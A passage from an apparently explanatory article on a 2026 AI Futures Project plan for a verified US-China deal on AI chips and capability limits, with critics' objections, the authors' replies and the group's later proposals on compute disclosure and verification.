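2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
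3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
4. They set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones.

One objection to the plan is that China would cheat. The group estimates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of chips, it would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence with them. The deal therefore doesn't have to last forever, but it does have to achieve its purpose before a hidden project can reach superintelligence.

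Kokotajlo and his co-authors made some concessions to their audience. They called payments to citizens a "citizen's dividend" instead of a universal basic income, and moved a discussion of how to divide up galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington. But Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was analysis, not persuasion, and that they would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing".

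The detail gave critics more to attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one passage, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree, although each could by then destroy the other's computing power. The critic also fears that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation, and would work with much more private use of AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, suggests that one absurd premise is reason enough to dismiss a whole scenario.

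This plan would be hard to cite in favour of a race with China, since its main proposal is a deal with China. But readers misread it in other ways. The author who replied to the critic complained that some people had assumed AI safety advocates wanted to concentrate power, though the plan tries to spread AI among more companies and countries. The plan's length may be part of the problem. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched it, they wrote that summaries "don't really do it justice", but most people will read only a summary.

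The group has since made smaller proposals. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, on 10 November it called for companies to disclose verifiably how they divide up their computing power. Two weeks later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could check each other's safety commitments, drawing on their past cooperation. A disclosure rule would be much easier to pass than a treaty, but a company could obey it and still race to build advanced AI.
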